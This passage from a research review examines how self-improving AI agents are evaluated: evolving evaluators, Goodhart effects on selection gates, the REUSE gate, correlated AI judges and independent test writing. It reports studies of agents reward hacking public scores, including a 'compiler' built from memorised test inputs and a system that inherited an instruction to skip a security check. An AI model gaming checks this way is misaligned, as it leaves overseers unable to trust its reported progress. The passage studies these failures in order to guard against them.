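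The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the task agents that depend on it, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers with real accept or reject decisions. Iacob and colleagues call these examples the ground-truth anchor.

At the end of an epoch, a candidate evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it does better on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. A candidate that judged 9 of 10 examples correctly gets about 0.64, so it wouldn't replace a frozen evaluator that judged 80 of 100 correctly, which gets about 0.73. The candidate's ratings of the task agents don't affect the decision, so it can't replace the frozen evaluator by giving them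 high ratings.

The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after an evaluator was replaced (a rank correlation of at least 0.90), because the old evaluator's judgements still dominated the record. When the old scores were deleted, each new evaluator changed the order of the agents in the archive.

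The agents that an evaluator's scores favoured remain after those scores are deleted. Pu and colleagues describe a related risk in an experiment by Roesner and Kohno. Contaminated benchmark tasks led a self-improving system to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

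Replacing evaluators also means rescoring old agents. If the system rescored them after every evaluation, the work would grow with the square of the number of evaluations. Iacob and colleagues therefore space the replacements further and further apart. If each interval ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, the system rescores at most two old results for every evaluation in its budget. It also rescores an agent only when the search returns to it.

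### What the changing evaluators achieved

The best evidence comes from coding, where tests can check the final programs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search that used only the tests. On Polyglot, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%, and the new system used fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process). Each method's search was run only once, so luck could account for some of the difference.

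One experiment did repeat the searches. The system wrote reward functions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Iacob and colleagues changed the walking task by putting a growing obstacle in the robot's path, rather than replacing a judge, and then tested whether the same code could teach the robot to jump. The average jumping score over five searches was 0.365, compared with 0.306 when the walking task stayed the same.

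In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best new writer's papers and 21.8% of the baseline's. The new writer came from a search that used about five times as many tokens, but another writer from the same search reached 38.8% with nearly the same token use as the baseline. The panel included the system's own reviewer. Without it, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. But no person read the papers, and the result may partly reflect what AI reviewers tend to accept.

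The proof-writing results show how much a system's own grader can affect its ranking. A panel of three AI graders, one of which came from the new system, gave that system's best prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator baseline. Without the system's own grader, the human-designed prover was slightly ahead, by 4.08 to 4.03, and the baseline had 3.60. These averages imply that the system's own grader gave its prover about 4.9 points, while the other two gave it an average of about 4. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, on 55.0% of its proofs compared with 48.3% for the new prover.

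### The price of an independent standard

The anchor requires labels from outside the system. Iacob and colleagues used existing collections of conference decisions, human grades for Olympiad proofs, and accepted and rejected code changes. They had to divide each collection into three parts: one for the system to learn from, one for choosing evaluators and one for the final test. For tasks without such labels, developers would have to pay experts to create them.

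Evaluation is also expensive, and Iacob and colleagues say it accounts for almost all of the cost. In paper reviewing, they kept GPT-5.5 for editing the agents and used a cheaper model for the reviewing. This cut the search cost by a factor of 13 with little loss of performance, but they have not yet tested the approach on coding or proofs.

The other limitation is that the anchor rewards only what its labels measure, and more labels of the same kind won't change that. The labels are conference decisions on papers by people, but the reviewer has to judge papers by an AI system. The reviewer from the baseline search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, the new system also rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the labelled human papers and 29% to 31%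 of the AI papers.

Equal acceptance rates for AI and human papers are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody had established. The added reward favours rejecting an AI paper whether or not the paper deserves rejection. The reviewer still agreed with 80% of the conference decisions, but the more lenient baseline reviewer agreed with more, and this figure covers only the human papers. To check its verdicts on AI papers, the developers would need experts to judge a sample of those papers, and to judge new samples as the writers changed.

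## Repeated selection against the same fixed test

A fixed test with trustworthy answers, such as the labelled examples that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses to choose its evaluators, doesn't change along with the system, but it can still become less useful with repeated use. Each time a gate selects the highest-scoring version, it favours versions that happen to suit the test's particular cases. After enough rounds, some of the measured progress may be limited to those cases.

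### Why the winner's score is too high

A gate that selects high scores also selects good luck, the effect that Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart.

Suppose that candidates' true gains over the incumbent average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The test adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a candidate measures +4, its expected true gain is

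4 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.8.

On average, four fifths of the measured gain is luck. A test with four times as many cases would halve the standard deviation of the error and raise the expected true gain to 2.0.

A measured gain is also weaker evidence when the average proposal is worse. Once a system has made the easy improvements, most new changes may well lower its performance. If the average proposal loses 1 point, a candidate that measures +4 has an expected true gain of −1 + (4 + 1)/5 = 0. The same measured gain can therefore be good evidence of improvement early in a run but not later.

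### When a few errors are huge

If gains and errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected gain. This is no longer true if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but still much more common than very large true gains.

For example, suppose true gains have the same distribution as before, and the test exactly measures the gains of 999 candidates in 1,000. For the remaining one, a fault in the scoring program adds between 0 and 100 points, with every amount equally likely.

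| Measured gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|
| +2 | 2.0 |
| +4 | 3.7 |
| +5 | 0.65 |
| +6 | 0.004 |

A true gain of 6 points is so rare that nearly every candidate measured at +6 scored that high because of the fault. The fault affects good and bad candidates alike, so these candidates are no better than average. The best-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a much higher score than the best-scoring of 10, but its expected true gain is only about 0.1 points, compared with about 1.5 for the best of 10.

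In the limiting case, extreme selection works no better than choosing at random. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, a slightly misleading name because the result is also no worse than random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, modelled a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and worked out how the effect of stronger selection depends on the error's distribution. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the expected value of the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. If the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponentially distributed, the expected value eventually stops rising. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the expected value first rises and then falls sharply.

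For the heavy-tailed case, they give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ across all options, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A gate that keeps the best of eight candidates selects the top 12.5%, so by this rule it would need a correlation above 0.99.

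These results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. A program that exploits a fault in the test may also be worse than average at the real task, and then strong selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme example in which the harm has no limit.

A larger test doesn't necessarily solve this problem. With many cases, sampling error in a pass/fail test is close to normally distributed and rarely huge, so huge errors usually come from a flaw in the measure, which remains when developers add cases. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied flawed measures without sampling noise by training simulated agents on a reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised harder. One of their remedies is to stop optimising early.

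### Programs that improve only on the public score

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of false progress in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they reprint in *SpecBench*. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote programs for 100 steps to improve a public score, while the researchers kept a second evaluation private.

One set of 43 tasks came from KernelBench, where an agent speeds up kernels, which are small routines that run on a graphics processor. The public score was the speed of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. The study also included ten problems from ALE-Bench, which asks for good approximate solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. For these problems, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered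 the full set.

The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private score. By this definition, the rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The researchers call these last two figures the rate of reward hacking in their abstract, but describe them as the difference between the two shares in their results section.

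The KernelBench figures don't measure the effect of reuse alone, because the private evaluation also covers more of the task. An agent could honestly double the speed of a kernel that takes up 1% of the training time and reduce the total by only 0.5%. ALE-Bench is a better guide to the effect of reuse, since its public and private scores measure the same thing on different cases. But the study doesn't report how the ALE-Bench rate changed with the number of steps.

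Asking the agents to check their progress for reward hacking did not reliably help. When they did this after each improvement in the public score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Zhao and colleagues then built SpecBench, a set of 30 larger programming tasks with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combine them. More steps did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and the largest gaps often grew. As with KernelBench, this is partly because the visible tests are narrower than the hidden ones.

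A longer search doesn't necessarily increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell over successive versions of an agent, although those tasks were not used to choose the versions. The system deliberately used different signals to guide the agent's own work and to select between agents, but the experiment did not identify which changes to the agent caused the fall.

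### How a sound test lets false promotions through

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a test whose only flaw is its limited size. They separate three sources of false promotions: selection within a round, repeated testing and adaptive dependence.

Selecting the highest scorer among several candidates in a round favors lucky ones. If eight candidates are all as good as the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest scorer will appear about 2.8 points better than the incumbent on average.

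Repeated testing gives worthless candidates more chances to pass by luck. If a gate wrongly accepts a worthless candidate 5% of the time, 100 rounds with one such candidate each will produce five false promotions on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

These two problems would occur even if every round used new test cases, and both have standard corrections. Adaptive dependence occurs because the system learns from earlier results on the same cases. Later candidates then depend on the test, but the usual statistical methods assume they are independent of it.

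For example, suppose a test has 101 yes/no questions, and a system submits 99 programs that each answer by a fixed, randomly chosen rule. After each submission, the system learns only whether the program got more than half of the questions right. It keeps the programs that did, reverses the answers of the rest, and combines all 99 into one program that gives the majority answer. On average, this program gets about 79% of the test questions right, but only 50% of new ones.

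Each verdict in this example revealed little about the test, but the final program used all 99. The same applies to SEAL's accept-or-reject answers.

Using fresh cases each round would stop a system from learning the test in this way, but it takes a lot of cases. If developers divided 2,000 cases among 100 rounds, each round would get 20. Two versions that disagree on 10% of cases would typically disagree on only two of those 20. Even if the candidate won both, the evidence would be very weak, because that would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

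### Counting the possible histories

To make reuse safe, Sun and colleagues propose a gate called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). It compares each candidate with the incumbent on the same pass/fail cases and ignores those on which they get the same result. Let M be the number of cases on which they differ, and n₊ the number of those that the candidate passes and the incumbent fails. If the candidate is no better overall, its chance of winning each disagreement is at most one half. The gate therefore calculates

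p = P(at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin).

A sign test compares two versions of a system using only the cases where one passes and the other fails. If the versions disagree on 200 of 2,000 cases and the candidate wins 120 of them, its measured gain is 2 percentage points and the one-sided p-value is about 0.003. For a single comparison chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence of improvement.

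To deal with adaptive dependence, REUSE tells the system only which candidate it accepted, if any. With one candidate per round, there are two possible answers, accept or reject. If the gate revealed how many of the 2,000 cases the candidate passed, there would be 2,001. After three rounds, there are 8 possible histories with accept-or-reject answers, compared with about 8 billion if the gate revealed the number of passes.

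The gate can correct for every possible sequence of its decisions if there are few enough. Once the starting system, the development data and all the system's random choices are fixed, each sequence of decisions determines which candidates the system will propose next. In principle, someone could write out the tree of possible runs before opening the test. Every comparison in that tree would be between programs chosen independently of the test cases, so the sign test would be valid for each one. The real run follows one path through the tree, so if the error probabilities for all the comparisons in the tree add up to at most 5%, the chance of any false promotion in that run is also at most 5%.

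Suppose each round has K candidates and the system has made p promotions before round t. There are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose which p of the t − 1 earlier rounds had promotions, and each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible histories. With two candidates per round, four histories reach round 3 with one promotion, because either candidate could have been promoted in either earlier round.

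REUSE divides its total error budget α among all these comparisons. Each one gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹].

The first two factors in the denominator divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions. C(t − 1, p) and Kᵖ cover the possible histories, and the extra K covers the candidates in the current round. In the experiments, the sign test used half of δ, and a lower limit on the size of each gain used the other half. Developers can use this limit to track total progress.

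### The price of reuse

As the budget for each comparison shrinks, the gate needs stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that it can reliably detect:

Δ = √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of test cases and d is the share on which the two versions disagree. The table applies the formula to a test with 2,000 cases, 10% disagreement and a total error budget of 5%.

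| Situation | Budget for the comparison (δ) | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, one candidate per round | 0.0125 | 2.3 points |
| Round 100 after three promotions, one candidate per round | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 5.3 points |
| Round 100 after three promotions, eight candidates per round | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.0 points |

The candidate that won 120 of 200 disagreements would pass in round 1, but a candidate in the last row would have to win nearly 160. This is a serious limitation, because improvements usually get smaller as a system matures, while passing the gate requires larger ones.

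Developers can keep the smallest detectable gain lower by using the test less often. A system can try its ideas on separate development data and submit only the most promising candidate to the reused test. Rounds without a submission don't count as uses of the test. On the fourth submission, after three promotions, the smallest detectable gain is about 3.1 points, however many ideas the system has tried on its development data. Adding test cases also helps, but halving the smallest detectable gain takes four times as many.

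Sun and colleagues prove that, for a natural class of gates that compare a score with a threshold, any formula for the threshold must raise it as the number of promotions grows. If the threshold rises too slowly, a system that sees only the gate's decisions can find features that the test happens to favour and combine them into a worthless candidate that passes. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't cover every possible gate for pass/fail tests.

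### A trial on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one classification task, which was to predict from measurements such as elevation and soil type whether a patch of forest had a particular type of cover. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes per round to the settings of a standard machine-learning program. The researchers did 30 runs of 200 rounds for each gate and test size. They measured true gains on 50,000 examples that the system never used.

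Two of the rival gates imitate published methods. One is based on PACE (Shawn, 2026), which tests candidates sequentially and limits the error rate of each decision. This gate tests every candidate at the 5% level. The other is based on SGM, a "statistical Gödel machine" (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares a total error budget among its tests. This gate divides 5% equally among the 1,600 candidates that a run could produce. The simplest gate accepts whichever of the eight candidates has the largest positive gain on the test.

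| Gate | True gain, 2,000 cases | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 cases | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| SGM-style | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 points | 0 |

With 2,000 cases, 19% of the simplest gate's promotions were false, while REUSE made no false promotions and finished with almost the same true gain. The false promotions did little damage to the final result because most were small. The worst lost 0.89 points, and the test overstated the simplest gate's total gain by an average of 0.43 points. Avoiding false promotions would matter much more in a system where one bad change could delete data or open a security hole.

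The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. With REUSE, the system worked on a draft, checked it on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the reused test only when it looked clearly better, whereas the other gates tested every round's candidates. In a separate set of ten runs with 2,000 cases, the system with REUSE used the test about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round. It still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 cases it accepted only one change per run on average. Much of REUSE's success in the main comparison therefore probably came from screening candidates first.

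The test itself also helped prevent false promotions. In another ten runs, the researchers weakened the screening by using only 500 development examples and a lower threshold. REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the incumbent, and none of its 47 promotions was false. Without the test, the system made six false promotions in five of the ten runs, though the final gains were similar.

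It is less clear that adaptive dependence caused much trouble here. The SGM-style gate made no allowance for it and revealed test scores to the system, but made no false promotions at either test size. The simplest gate's problems may have come mostly from selection within rounds and repeated testing. The language model could also change only two settings at a time, so it had little room to tailor a candidate to the test, far less than an agent that can rewrite its whole program.

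REUSE's lower limit on total progress is safe but far below the true gain. In the separate set of ten runs, the system's true gain averaged 6.38 points, while the guaranteed gain averaged 0.74. A developer who needs to know how much the system has improved would get a better estimate from a fresh test at the end.

### Other ways to limit what a test reveals

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers worked on this problem before self-improving agents became common. Sun and colleagues mention two approaches from 2015. The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is a method for running a competition leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission is a significant improvement. Like REUSE, it withholds small differences that competitors could use to learn about the test. But a competitor who improves significantly still gets a score, which reveals more than being told only that the submission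 was accepted.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout lets an analyst query the test data while limiting how much the answers reveal about it. One of their methods uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single test case has much influence on an answer. This lets the analyst base each question on earlier answers. A system could therefore learn more about why a candidate failed than it would from REUSE. Sun and colleagues suggest rounded or privatised scores as a possible extension of their own method, provided the error budget accounts for the extra information.

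SGM and PACE make a gate less likely to accept a candidate that scored well by luck, but according to Sun and colleagues, their guarantees assume that each candidate is independent of the test cases. That assumption is reasonable if every decision uses fresh cases, but it may be false when a system learns from its results on a fixed test, even if the error budget is very strict.

### Why reused benchmarks often hold up

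Reused benchmarks often cause less overfitting (adaptation to the test's particular cases) than the worst-case theory allows. Sun and colleagues cite three works on this point: the ImageNet replication, in which models mostly kept their ranking when tested on new photographs; a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues; and a 2026 paper by Bertran, Roth and Wu on machine-learning research agents.

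The forest experiment shows a similar pattern. If a run produced 1,600 worthless candidates that each disagreed with the incumbent on 10% of the 2,000 cases, and their errors were independent, the best would appear to gain about 2.4 points by luck. In the experiment, the simplest gate's measured gain was too high by only 0.43 points, even though it accepted 13 changes per run.

One reason is that real candidates tend to resemble each other. If two programs give nearly the same answers, testing both is hardly more likely to produce a lucky high score than testing one. Another reason is that many changes are too simple to fit the test closely. A change that takes 20 bits to describe is one of only about a million possibilities, far fewer than the number of ways to make a separate choice for each of 2,000 cases.

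These reasons may not apply to a system that writes long programs and can see the test cases. In SpecBench, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. People who work on public benchmarks usually also want their methods to work elsewhere, whereas an automatic gate selects only for the score. The record of public benchmarks is therefore a good reason not to assume that reuse makes every test unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee that a test will stay reliable when self-improving agents are repeatedly selected against it.

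### The distribution that the guarantee covers

REUSE's guarantee applies to the distribution the test was drawn from, but doesn't establish that this distribution matches deployment. In the earlier example of a test with too few hard cases, the candidate scored higher than the incumbent but did worse in deployment. With enough test cases, REUSE would accept this candidate, and its guarantee would hold, because the candidate is better on the test's distribution.

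The guarantee also requires the test to be independent of the starting system and the development data. A public benchmark may fail this condition before the first round if some of its answers were in the language model's training data. Hiding scores during the run wouldn't make the test independent again.

A test that originally matched deployment can become outdated as users bring new kinds of task. A system may also attract harder work as it becomes more capable. Developers then need new cases from deployment and a new error budget for the new test.

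## Whether tests by another author are independent

If people can't keep up with a system's edits, a second AI agent is the obvious substitute for writing outside tests. Its tests are useful only if it avoids at least some of the first agent's mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that even authors who never communicate tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so using a separate agent isn't enough. The second agent could also differ from the first in its context, underlying model, testing method or source for the specification.

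### A fresh context

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a coding agent, the builder, that interprets a specification. If its interpretation is wrong, the builder's program and tests may share the mistake. A second agent reduces this risk only if it doesn't pick up the same interpretation from the builder's code, notes or tests.

In the shop example, suppose the specification says "free delivery on orders of £50 or more" and doesn't mention discounts. A test writer who reads the checkout program's code will see that it compares the price before the discount with £50, and may assume this is correct. Someone who has read only the specification may use the price after the discount, or notice that the specification doesn't say which price to use.

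Sion and April tried using separate test writers on three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. Other agents then wrote tests in fresh contexts. The researchers ran all the tests on 46 faulty versions, each with one planted error that the example tests given to the builder didn't catch.

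| Test writer | Material it saw | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, example tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, code later | 85.1% |

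The faults the builder missed were mostly in subtle combinations of requirements. For example, the payment service used a key to stop a repeated request from charging a customer twice, and had to tie that key to the user rather than to the login session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it, so a faulty version that tied the key to the session passed all the builder's tests.

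These results don't test the argument about inherited interpretations, because the builder never misread a specification. All its programs for the three services passed the hidden tests. Reading the code may have done no harm because the code contained no mistaken interpretation.

The agents' questions hint that inheritance matters. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, including whether an empty key was valid. The agent that saw only the specification asked about this in three of five runs, while the agent that read the specification and code together never did. The code had already settled the question, so the second agent may not have noticed that it was open. However, GPT-5.5 never asked either, although it read the specification first.

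It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fresh context. The separate test writers used 67,000 to 126,000 extra tokens per service, and those that read the code could add tests for artificial bugs that their first tests had missed. The builder had no comparable second attempt, so a fairer control would give it the same budget in its original context.

The experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence that context matters, because removing the false sentence from the test writer's instructions helped even when the same model wrote both the programs and the tests. But nobody has yet shown that a fresh copy of a model avoids a mistake the original made by misreading a correct specification.

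Sion and April also couldn't measure how often a gate based on these tests would stop a faulty program, because no builder produced one. They could measure false alarms, and after they allowed for a fault in their own test-running software, the suite that caught the most faults still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases. Only 0.7% of its tests were wrong, but when a gate requires every test to pass, one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program.

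### A different model

A mistake that persists in a fresh context might disappear with a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
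| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

More accurate models agreed more often. For two HELM models from different companies, the researchers' regression predicts about 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing an architecture each add about seven points.

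Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Similarity rose with capability, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

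Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that give the right answer will agree and both be marked wrong. This would happen more often with accurate models.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which averaged 66% accuracy on the same pairs.

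We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much a second judge's agreement is worth. Suppose the first judge is right 92% of the time and the second answers the same question without seeing the first's choice. There are only two options, so if both are wrong, they agree.

| Second judge | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
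| 92% accurate, independent errors | 92% | 8% | 11.5 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 96% | 60% | 1.6 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 67% | 45% | 1.5 |

The weaker judge catches more of the first judge's mistakes (55% compared with 40%), but it also objects to a third of the right answers, so agreement from either judge is weak evidence. Adding judges doesn't solve this if their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

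These studies used multiple-choice questions or judgements, and the pattern may differ for code. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found. The models were mostly older or smaller, and the measure of overlap may explain part of the difference, because it can't reach its maximum when one program fails far fewer tests than the other. A vote among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five.

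But programs by different agents can still contain the same mistake. In the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. One condition in the task was whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the radii are 13 and 5. A test writer who took the same shortcut would expect these points not to fit inside a circle of radius 6, and would mark a correct program as wrong.

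In Sion and April's comparison, tests by GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than tests by a fresh copy of the builder's model. But they compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at this task, so the result doesn't settle whether a different model writes better tests.

### Different testing methods

Mutation testing, the method behind TestSuiteBench's scores, counts how many slightly altered versions of a program (mutants) the tests catch. It can reveal gaps in a suite, but it can't show that the expected answers are right.

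Suppose the shop's faulty program gives free delivery if the price before the discount is at least £50. Its author writes two tests. An order for £50 without a discount should get free delivery, and so should an order for £60 with a £15 discount. A tool then makes three mutants of the program:

| Change to the faulty program | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Require more than £50 instead of at least £50 | The £50 order |
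| Raise the limit from £50 to £60 | The £50 order |
| Use the price after the discount | The £60 order with a £15 discount |

The tests catch all three mutants, so their mutation score is perfect. But the last mutant is the correct program, and the test that catches it has the wrong expected answer. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect changes to the original program, so if that program follows the wrong rule, a perfect score may mean that the tests thoroughly enforce that rule.

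Even when the starting program is correct, ordinary mutants can be easier to catch than realistic faults. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests caught about 95% of mutants and GPT-5.5's tests caught about 97%, but each suite caught 85% of the planted faults.

In property-based testing, the author states something that must be true of every output, and a tool generates many inputs to look for an exception. For the shop, the property might be that delivery costs either nothing or the standard fee. Random orders will probably include discounts even if the author wouldn't have thought to test them. The faulty program still passes, because it charges one of the two permitted amounts. A stronger property, that customers who pay less than £50 for their goods must pay for delivery, would expose the fault, but an author who misunderstood the rule wouldn't write it.

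A metamorphic relation describes how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a certain way, as in the earlier check that shuffling a list leaves its median unchanged. In the shop, replacing one £60 item with two £30 items shouldn't change the delivery charge. The faulty program passes this check too, because the relation holds for both the right rule and the wrong one.

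Comparing a £60 order discounted by £15 with an undiscounted £45 order would expose the error, because the faulty program charges for delivery only on the undiscounted order. Someone could suggest this comparison without knowing the £50 limit, if they knew that the shop treats customers who pay the same amount alike. A different method can therefore bring in different knowledge about the task.

### Test writers who look for failures

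Sion and April argue that a test writer rewarded when the program passes has the same incentive as the builder. They didn't test different rewards, but in the earlier experiment Codex's checks improved greatly once Codex knew what the checks were for.

Programming competitions show how much hostile test writers can contribute. On Codeforces, competitors can propose a "hack", an input designed to break another competitor's program that has passed the official tests. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used these hacks to test formal specifications, which are precise logical descriptions of what a program must do. They asked AI agents to write the specifications from competition problems, then checked whether each one accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid or incorrect ones.

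| Model | Specifications that accepted everything they should | Specifications that also rejected everything they should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Most of the cases that a specification should reject came from hacks, and these cases exposed errors that the official tests had missed. The official tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs, so they can't show whether a specification accepts too much. The competitors' skill therefore doesn't fully explain the drop.

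A reward for finding failures needs a reliable way to decide whether a program has failed. If an agent earned a point whenever a program failed its test, it could write a test that wrongly expects free delivery on a £20 order, and every correct program would fail. Codeforces avoids this by checking that each proposed input is valid and judging the program's output with its own checker, so the competitor only has to find a difficult input. Without such checks, a test writer who is trying to break the program may find cases that the builder forgot, but the expected answers still depend on the test writer's understanding of the task.

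### Proof against the wrong specification

If a program has a formal specification, a verifier can check a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. Easy or missing test cases are then no longer a problem, but the specification itself may be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the first position where the number occurs, or −1 if it isn't there. A specification for this task can go wrong in several ways:

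| Mistake in the specification | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|
| It requires every entry to be larger than the previous one | A program that fails on lists with repeated entries can pass |
| It doesn't require the list to be sorted | A correct program that relies on sorting will fail |
| It never accepts −1 as an answer | A correct program will fail |
| It accepts any position where the number occurs | A program that returns the last position can pass |

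Someone has a reason to look for the mistake when a correct program fails, but not when a faulty program passes, because the proof is valid and nothing appears wrong.

Writing a correct specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output. For the 187 of these problems with results for the model's Python programs, 153 programs (82%) were correct, so the model had understood most of the problems well enough to solve them. The agents had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and had to write for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Some errors may have occurred because the formal language was difficult, not because the model misunderstood the task.

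The previous table shows that about 45% of GPT-5.3-Codex's failed specifications accepted everything they should but also something they should have rejected. The model didn't reliably find such errors when asked to review its own work. It approved 49 of 191 specifications that compiled but were wrong.

Published specifications can be wrong too. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks. They use property-based testing to check a specification before anyone writes the program. In one example, the program had to decide whether a list could have been made by sorting numbers and then rotating them, as in [4, 1, 2, 3]. A draft specification required the list to have this form whenever the program answered "true", but required nothing when it answered "false". A program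 that always answered "false" would have satisfied it. The random tests found the gap by trying "false" on [1, 2, 3], where the expected answer was "true".

A language model writes both the specification and the examples used to check it. It takes some examples from the task description and makes up others. If it has misunderstood the task, the made-up examples may agree with the faulty specification.

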